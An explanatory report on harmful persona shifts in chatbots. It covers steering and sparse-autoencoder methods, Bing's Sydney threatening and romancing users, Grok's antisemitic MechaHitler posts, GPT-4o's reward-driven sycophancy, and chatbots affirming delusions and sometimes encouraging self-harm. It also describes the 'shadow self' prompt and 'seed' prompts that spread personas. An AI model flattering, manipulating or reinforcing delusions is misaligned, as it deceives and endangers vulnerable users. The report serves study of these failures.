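# Harmful persona shifts in chatbots: what sets them off, why the inner cause is hard to find, and whether fixes hold

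## How a chatbot gets its character, and how researchers look inside it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok is a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. A company has trained it to answer as a helpful assistant. In a harmful persona shift, the chatbot starts to write as a different character, such as a hostile, flattering, mystical or malicious one. These shifts have appeared in widely used products, and researchers have also produced them deliberately in the lab. They can follow a long conversation, a changed instruction, or further training on a narrow set of bad examples.

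### From text prediction to the Assistant

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they use an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next in each document. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then produced scraps of web text about executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, replied with two sentences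 about Bush and his dates in office.

People wrote most of the text that a model is trained on, and a passage by an angry forum poster continues differently from one by a patient nurse. The model predicts text better if it takes into account who is speaking and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he also wants. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only if David wants the job and Linda doesn't know it.

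Researchers call such a character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because persona and situation together predict the writing. A chatbot's persona is the character the model is acting as, which observers identify from consistent tone, values and claims about itself. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about inner experience, so calling a persona hostile means only that it writes hostile text. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about a chatbot's character in human terms, whether or not the character is conscious.

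A base model can already act as a crude assistant if it has the right text to continue. In one early method, developers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's question and let the model write the Assistant's next turn. The second stage, post-training, builds this role into the weights. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example dialogues, still using next-word prediction. Reinforcement learning follows. In the classic recipe that Lambert describes, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot then writes many answers to each prompt, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make answers with higher rewards more likely. Developers now also use programs to check some answers, such as solutions to mathematics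 problems, and reward the correct ones.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model exact words to imitate, while reinforcement learning only scores its answers, so a habit of tone that happens to raise the score can grow stronger even if no one wrote it into an example. Both methods focus on the assistant's side of the conversation. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out that the standard procedure computes its corrections only on the assistant's words and uses the user's words only as context. This training produces the Assistant persona, the model's helpful default character.

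Researchers debate how much of the base model's repertoire of characters survives post-training. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines one character and leaves the machinery for simulating others in place. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, without the usual dialogue markers, it continued the line as if it were part of a programming notebook file instead of writing a poem, much as a base model would. Another of their tests fits this account less well. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the message. It wrote the outcome leading to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, while the base model, across many variants of the test, gave the two outcomes about even odds.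 Post-training had evidently changed how the model writes the user's words as well as the Assistant's. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* traced the same bias in OLMo 3, an open model with published training stages. The bias appeared when developers trained the "Instruct" version on pairs of better and worse answers, but it did not appear at any stage of the parallel "Think" version. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

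### Two routes to a persona shift

Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, but the character it shows still depends on the text it is given. This text, called the context, normally starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company running the chatbot that users usually can't see. The conversation follows. To collect different characters, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used another model to help write five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. They then asked three chatbots 240 questions under those prompts. In many roles, the chatbots made no mention of being an AI, even though they had no extra training.

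Training can also give a model a new character. Lambert gives examples from versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that researchers had fine-tuned toward different personalities. Every version declined when asked where to buy steroids. The sarcastic one suggested the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one wrote about rivers carving stone. The models still refused despite their new personas, so a persona shift need not be harmful.

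A persona shift is any change from the Assistant persona to another character, caused by a change in the model's weights or its context. The usual way to change the weights of a finished model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The resulting shift persists across new conversations, although it may not show in all of them. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. A shift caused by context lasts only as long as the text that produced it remains in the model's context. Researchers use the term persona drift for a shift that happens during a conversation while the weights stay the same. Outsiders often cannot tell whether weights or context caused a shift, because a company can change both the weights and the system prompt in the same week, and users see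 only the answers.

### Activations, directions and steering

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations change with the text, while the model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. Each list of activations is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers have found that many traits correspond to particular directions in that space.

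Researchers commonly find such a direction by subtraction. In the "persona vectors" method Lambert describes, they instruct the model to display a trait and then to suppress it, average the activations over each set of answers, and take the difference between the averages.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, where real models have thousands. The average over its sarcastic answers is (5, 1, 4) and the average over its plain answers is (2, 1, 0). The difference is (3, 0, 4). Its length is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A new answer has the activations h = (3, 7, 2). To project h onto v, multiply the matching entries and add the results:

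3 × 0.6 + 7 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4

Another answer, with activations (1, 7, 0.5), has a projection of 1.0, so the first answer lies further in the sarcastic direction. The 7 adds nothing to the projection because the direction's middle number is 0.

Researchers can measure the projection before the answer begins. According to Lambert, its value at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the trait will appear. But a direction could correlate with sarcasm without causing it. To test for causation, researchers steer the model. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing h with h + αv, and observe how the output changes. With α = 2, the activations above become (4.2, 7, 3.6) and the projection rises to 5.4. A negative α lowers the projection. For a direction labelled "evil", Lambert describes slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggestions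 of manipulation and deception at 1.5, and extreme content at 2.5.

Changes in a model's output need to be measured separately. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) combines the projection with a second model's rating of the trait and with the steered model's choices in simple economic games, such as how much money it shares. This can reveal when the projection or rating shifts but the choices don't. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) likens steering to a "blunt instrument", since pushes strong enough to produce harmful answers sometimes produced incoherent or incomplete ones. If adding a direction makes a normal model malicious, that shows only that the direction can have this effect. Subtracting it from a model that already misbehaves is a better test of whether it contributed to that misbehavior.

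### Finding features nobody named in advance

Subtraction works only for traits that researchers have thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require them to choose traits in advance. An SAE is a separate, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and most features are inactive on most texts. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the label is an interpretation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

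With such a dictionary, researchers can compare a model before and after training, which they call model diffing. This works partly because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) notes from earlier work. Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and steered with the top-ranked ones. They selected the features that brought out the bad behaviour when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the fine-tuned one, then read the passages that activated those features. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for two models together and can pick out features that only one of them has. Most published uses compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, though *Cross-Architecture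 Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to models of different designs.

### What "the cause" can mean

Someone who asks why a chatbot changed character may be asking about the trigger (what a person said or changed just beforehand), the training cause (the data or reward that taught the behaviour), or the internal mechanism (the computation that produces it).

A harmless example from Marks and colleagues shows the difference between a behavior's trigger, its training cause and its mechanism. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if it were human. The trigger is the question, which anyone can test by rewording it and asking again. Marks and colleagues propose that the training cause is the pre-training text, where the Assistant borrows from the human writers. Testing this directly would mean training a model without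 such text, which would be enormously expensive. Researchers could establish the mechanism by finding the features that are active when the model writes "our" and showing that suppressing them removes the word.

Answering one question correctly can leave the others open. A company that deletes a bad line from a system prompt has removed one trigger, but different text may bring back the same character. Theories also differ in which question they address. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists accounts of emergent misalignment based on a persona direction inside the model, the intent implied by the training data, and properties of the training process. Each account rests on a different mix of models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test one against another.

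### How researchers count harmful answers

Most experiments on fine-tuned models report a misalignment rate. Researchers ask the model a fixed set of open-ended questions, often several times each, and a second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as coherent if its coherence score is above 50, and as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. For example, if 40 of a model's 400 answers are incoherent and 72 of the other 360 are misaligned, the rate is 72/360, or 20%.

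Every part of this procedure affects the result. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter definition, which required malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so their scores can't be directly compared with those from the usual method. The choice of questions can also hide a change entirely. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and compared the usual eight-question rate with separate tests of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of 0.00, yet their discrimination score had moved 18% of the way from its starting level to the worst possible one. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The eight-question rate did track the overall amount of change fairly well, with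 a rank correlation of 0.84, so it is a rough measure of how much went wrong but gives little information about what kind of character emerged.

Damage to a model's abilities can also look like malice. The model that changed most in that comparison, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.67 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its score may reflect this loss. The coherence threshold exists for a similar reason. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that without it, judges score garbled text as misaligned. But the threshold can also mislead, because steering strong enough to wreck a model's fluency leaves few coherent answers to count. The measured rate of misalignment can then fall even though the model is no safer.

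Judges make mistakes on readable answers too. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that many answers marked as misaligned were satirical, off-topic or garbled, or were refusals. They had the model answer again in such cases, and hand-checked a sample of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned. Judges also differ in how often they give extreme scores. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 81% of GPT-4.1-mini's scores were at one end of the scale or the other, compared with 39% of Claude Haiku 4.5's, although the two ranked the answers in a broadly similar order.

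Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested 42 judges on material in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people do, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the level found among people. Neither study scored malicious personas, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the findings are reason enough to trust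 a fall in the misalignment rate under one judge and one set of questions more than an equally large difference between rates reported in two papers.

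## Bing in 2023 and Grok in 2025: two hostile personas and the explanations their makers gave

In February 2023 the chat feature in Microsoft's Bing search engine, writing under the name Sydney, professed love to one journalist and threatened another. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Both companies blamed the text their models were given. Microsoft pointed to long and provocative conversations, and xAI pointed to a set of stray instructions. Outsiders could not examine either model's weights or activations, so they had to judge these explanations against transcripts, dates and what happened after each fix.

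### Sydney

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. It used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's description of the product's safeguards, lists the model's inputs for each user message: the message itself, the recent conversation, the top web search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's name for the system prompt.

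In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, Bing's chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. Its replies became more hostile when he asked it to explain itself. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. According to NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), it also called him ugly, short and unathletic.

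*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) gives a fuller record. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours on 14 February and published the transcript. At first it wrote as the Assistant persona. It called itself Bing, declined to reveal its code name and wrote that it felt good about its rules. Roose then described Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed traits, and asked the chatbot to write from its shadow self with as few filters as possible. It called the exercise an experiment and listed wishes to be free, powerful and alive. About an hour in, it told him that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it during development, and that it was in love with him. When Roose answered that he was happily married, it wrote that he was not. When he asked for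 help buying a rake, it gave ordinary shopping advice with links, then returned to the subject of love.

Roose had asked for the dark wishes but not for the declaration of love. However, he had just told the chatbot that he felt good about it and liked its honesty and vulnerability, so a warm reply was a natural continuation. Well into the shift, one practical question about rakes brought back the helpful persona for a single answer. This suggests that the conversation was making one character more likely than another and had not damaged the model's ability to act as an assistant.

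### Long sessions and the cap on turns

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft believed this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The post added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful" among a million testers' previews.

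Both reasons fit parts of the record. The worst exchanges were long, and Roose's questions set much of the tone. Mirroring is a weaker explanation for why the chatbot kept pressing him after he had repeatedly tried to change the subject. By then its own declarations made up a good part of the conversation, and the model, which works by continuing text, may have been continuing those. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why Bing had confessed love or revealed dark desires. He said only that, in general, the further a user leads a model away from reality, the further it goes.

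Microsoft's first fix was to limit the length of conversations. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 turns per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context. According to the post, most people found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

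Microsoft soon raised the limit from five turns to six and introduced a switch between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" tones. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported that the next increase came with a tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's words, the search results and its own earlier replies. Digital Trends (2023) reported a limit of ten turns on 8 March, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported 20 by the end of that month. Twenty turns is more than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said the trouble arose, so by then the company was evidently relying on something other than short sessions.

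The tagging system suggests a more specific fault than conversation length. A model that can't distinguish its own lines from the user's is likely to continue a quarrel, regardless of whose turn it is. But this explanation is hard to confirm, because Microsoft was changing the product daily during the preview and published no comparison of long conversations with and without the tags. In April, Microsoft named the problem "conversational drift" and described it as very long chats producing repetitive or unhelpful answers or an unintended tone. It still listed the turn limit as the remedy and was still evaluating others.

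None of these documents explains why a long conversation produced a lovesick, vengeful character rather than a bored or rambling one. Roose guessed that the character came from science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, treats the transcript as improvised theatre in which the hidden instructions and the user's lead set the scene. That explains the shadow self better than it explains the remarks about Roose's marriage. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that Sydney had rattled users before the February launch, so Roose's unusual questions can't be the full explanation.

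Insufficient training is another possible cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against integrating the model without training it further. Less post-training might make the Assistant persona less stable and easier for a long or emotional conversation to displace. To test this, Microsoft or OpenAI would have had to replay the same conversations on versions of the model with more and less training. Microsoft's accounts don't describe such a test.

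### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok has an account on the social network X, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. Its context includes whatever strangers have written in the thread and any posts it finds by searching.

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". xAI changed the published system prompt around that weekend. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) dates one change to Monday 7 July. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. eWeek counted several prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

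On Tuesday 8 July a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. CBS News reported that Grok named her as "Cindy Steinberg", wrote that she was celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and added of her surname, "Every damn time, as they say." When other users asked what that meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in far-left activism. Someone asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, and Grok answered Adolf Hitler. The identification was false: NPR, in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), reported finding what appeared to be the source video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods. Grok was also calling itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and later described its use of the name as satire.

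Grok was hostile on more than one subject. Maginative reported that Poland planned to complain to the European Commission about its remarks on Polish politicians, and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan. The new persona was also inconsistent. In one post Grok condemned Nazism "unequivocally", and CBS News described conversations in which it admitted the Steinberg error and then resumed the antisemitic remarks.

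xAI published its explanation on the night of 11 July. According to xAI, an update to code "upstream" of the bot went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and appended a set of deprecated instructions to Grok's prompt. The company switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM the next day, a little over 16 hours later. Its engineers then ran ablations, tests in which they remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and singled out three of the appended instructions:

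- to speak bluntly, without worrying about offending "politically correct" people;
- to pick up the "tone, context and language" of a post and match them in the reply;
- to answer "just like a human" and hold the reader's interest, without repeating what the post already contained.

xAI said these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech. Another appended line called Grok a "maximally based" AI ("based" is internet slang for defying polite opinion), but xAI didn't list that line among the causes.

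### How well xAI's account holds up

xAI's account is more specific than Microsoft's. The company gives times, quotes the text and says it tested individual lines. It also explains that the fault got past its checks because it tests the model with the intended prompt before each release, and the appended lines weren't part of that prompt. But xAI gives no figures from its tests of individual lines, so outsiders can't tell whether removing one of the three lines ended the behaviour or only made it rarer.

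The faulty update does not explain all of Grok's behaviour, because some of it came earlier. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes an answer about Jewish executives in Hollywood that Gizmodo had reported on Sunday 6 July, at least a day before the update. The user had asked a leading question, and the answer was much milder than praise for Hitler. But in June, according to eWeek, Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" of the media as antisemitic. Its answers had therefore changed before the deprecated lines were added, and the published prompt was changing over the same days. The Decoder noted that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from that prompt on Tuesday night. In its later statement, xAI blamed the appended instructions and did not report what the published line contributed.

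Critics also disputed the claim that Grok had been echoing its users. In TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025), the historian Angus Johnston called that explanation "easily falsified", because in one thread Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reported unprompted Nazi references. xAI has a partial answer, because Grok may have picked up material from posts outside the thread. CBS News reported that users had noticed it seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. That would fit the general claim that the update made Grok "susceptible" to posts on X, but not the narrower mechanism in xAI's statement, which concerned earlier posts in the same thread.

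xAI described the faulty code as independent of the underlying language model, but Musk also blamed the model itself. He had first written that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, in posts that Maginative reproduced, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He promised that the next foundation model would be better.

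The two statements are compatible if they concern different things. The code that added the lines was separate from the model, but the model produced the praise for Hitler in response to those lines. xAI's ablations varied the instructions but not the model, so they can identify which lines matter for Grok but can't rule out a role for its training. To test that role, engineers would have to give the same instructions and threads to models trained on different text. The instructions would be the main explanation if every model produced MechaHitler, and Grok's training would be if only Grok did. An expert in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought that Grok's training data might have become more hateful as X relaxed its moderation, but said this was hard to establish without seeing the data. The article adds that such a gradual change would not explain a sudden shift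 after a single update.

Grok's own explanations do not help settle this, because a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is also generated text and can repeat whatever explanation is already circulating. During the incident, Grok attributed the Hitler post to "an earlier model iteration", and afterwards it blamed a bug. When X briefly suspended the account in August, Grok gave users several reasons, including a July update that it said had loosened its filters. AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reported Musk's reply that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

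### From three instructions to a character

In an earlier incident, in May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Because the instruction contained the subject of the remarks, the prompt explained them almost completely, and the main open question was who had written the instruction.

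The July instructions describe a manner that is blunt, human, engaging, unafraid to offend and matched to the surrounding conversation. They don't mention Jews or Hitler. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond, and compared the "politically incorrect" instruction to a dial. That comparison explains the amount of offensive text but not why the chatbot became a named character with a fixed enemy, since the same manner would suit a stand-up comedian or a rude newspaper columnist.

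The most likely explanation is that the model had learned which people tend to write that way. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that the appended instructions resemble language common in right-wing conspiracy circles. If this explanation is right, the model treated the instructions as a description of a speaker and filled in the rest of that speaker's opinions, much as Marks and colleagues' account of persona selection would predict. The threads on X could have further narrowed the choice of speaker by providing a tone to match.

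This interpretation was made after the event, and it would have fit just as well if Grok had taken on the persona of a comedian. To test it, xAI could look for features in the model that both the three lines and extremist posts activate, then suppress them while keeping the instructions in place. If the antisemitism disappeared but the bluntness stayed, those features would be part of the mechanism. xAI's statement reports only tests of the prompt's wording.

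### Deleted lines and a surname from the web

xAI deleted the appended instructions, restructured the code, and replayed simulated versions of the threads that had set off the posts. It also added monitoring and promised to publish the bot's new system prompt. Publication lets outsiders notice a change of wording, as reporters had done that week, but a published prompt file would not by itself reveal lines that other code adds later. The new prompt was not a retreat from the old one's politics, either. It still encouraged politically incorrect claims, The Decoder found, provided that they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", and it now told Grok to assume bias in posts by X users as well as in the media.

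Within a week the name MechaHitler reappeared. xAI had just released Grok 4, which sometimes gave that name when users asked for its surname. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, xAI said the model had no surname, searched the internet for one and found the meme about its predecessor. The same statement described a second fault. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with theirs.

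When Grok gave "MechaHitler" as its surname, the deprecated instructions were gone, and the trigger was coverage of the first incident. Giving that surname is much milder than praising Hitler, so this was at most a partial return of the July persona. xAI again responded by changing the prompt. It told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction.

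## GPT-4o: flattery, delusions and mystical personas in long conversations

Sydney and MechaHitler were hostile, and the public noticed quickly. GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024, went wrong in friendlier ways. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it made the chatbot flatter people so heavily. That spring, some people who talked with GPT-4o for weeks came to believe that they had awakened a conscious being or made a historic discovery, and the chatbot agreed with them. OpenAI has a fairly good explanation for the flattery, but the delusional conversations have several possible causes that are hard to separate.

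### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

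OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the reward in reinforcement learning combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

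A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and feedback 0.1, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely even though the scores from each signal haven't changed.

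The new model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user data, a decision it later called wrong. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had added to the reward in this update, so they were poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

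The quick rollback is good evidence that the update caused the change, but the evidence on which part of the update was responsible is weaker. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the new reward signal. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Solara and the spiral personas

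Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, used ChatGPT to outline her scripts. In spring 2025, it began writing that it had been her scribe through many lifetimes, Bond (2026) reports for NPR in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*. It called itself Solara, told her she was living in "spiral time", and said she would meet her soulmate at a beach on 27 April. Small was soon spending more than ten hours a day in these conversations. She believes in past lives, but says she never asked for role play. When she repeatedly asked whether the claims were real, the chatbot kept affirming them.

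Nobody came to the beach. When Small asked what had happened, the chatbot returned to ChatGPT's ordinary voice and apologised for leading her to expect a real event. It then went back to writing as Solara, told her that her soulmate wasn't ready, and promised a second meeting at a Los Angeles bookshop on 24 May. Nobody came to that one either. The sycophantic update can't fully explain Solara. The beach date fell within the few days when the update was live, but Small's immersion had begun earlier in April, and the bookshop date came almost four weeks after the rollback.

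Adele Lopez documented similar characters that other users described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which she posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. She looked through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and called the characters "spiral personas" because spirals were such a common theme. Typically, someone reported in April that their ChatGPT had "awakened". By May, they were posting manifestos the chatbot had written about its own consciousness, full of alchemical symbols and talk of recursion. Many people then took on projects such as campaigning for AI rights or sharing "seeds", prompts meant to bring out the same kind of persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and about half of them worked.

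Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the start of April. The vast majority involved GPT-4o. She considers psychosis the exception, and some cases seemed harmless to her. Heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed common among those affected.

Her evidence is mainly what people chose to post, and she found few full transcripts. It leaves out people who had the same experience but didn't post about it, and people who saw a mystical reply and closed the chat. Without a comparison group, the list of risk factors could partly describe who posts in such forums. The dates are more informative, because a change in posting habits alone would not easily explain why so many people reported an awakening in the same few weeks. But one person's posts can also prompt others to try the same thing.

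Lopez calls many of the personas parasitic because they reinforce false beliefs and get people to spread more of them. One commenter objected that this ignores what those people believed. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post its messages. The objection matters when looking for the cause, because text with instructions to copy it can spread even if the model has no goal, as long as enough readers take it seriously.

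### Transcripts from nineteen people

Researchers at Stanford University obtained actual conversations, which Lopez mostly lacked. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many participants came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The team used a language model to label the messages with 28 codes, including one for a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

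More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so within its next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation also tended to last more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn to it.

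The chatbots' safeguards were unreliable in these conversations. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in 16.7% of cases and encouraging or facilitating it in 33.3%. Moore and colleagues selected people who had been harmed, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

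A second analysis of the same logs, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), examined how users and the chatbot influenced each other. In its statistical model, delusional messages from either side make later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. The model fitted the data much better when influence ran both ways than when it came mainly from the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages also had a strong and stable influence on its later ones.

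In this analysis, "influence" means that one thing predicts another. The researchers couldn't rerun a conversation to see whether a person would have recovered sooner if the chatbot had disagreed. They also modelled only the chatbot's endorsements of delusions and left out its refusals and corrections.

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Like Small, they had often started with practical work. They then moved towards emotional support, role play or developing grand theories with the chatbot, which some came to treat as an intellectual authority. The researchers found the interviewees through an online community for people with that experience, and the interviewees were looking back on events they already regarded as delusional spirals.

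### Reported harm and proven causation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many people might be affected. It estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. In April the company had put its weekly users at 500 million, and 0.07% of that would be 350,000 people.

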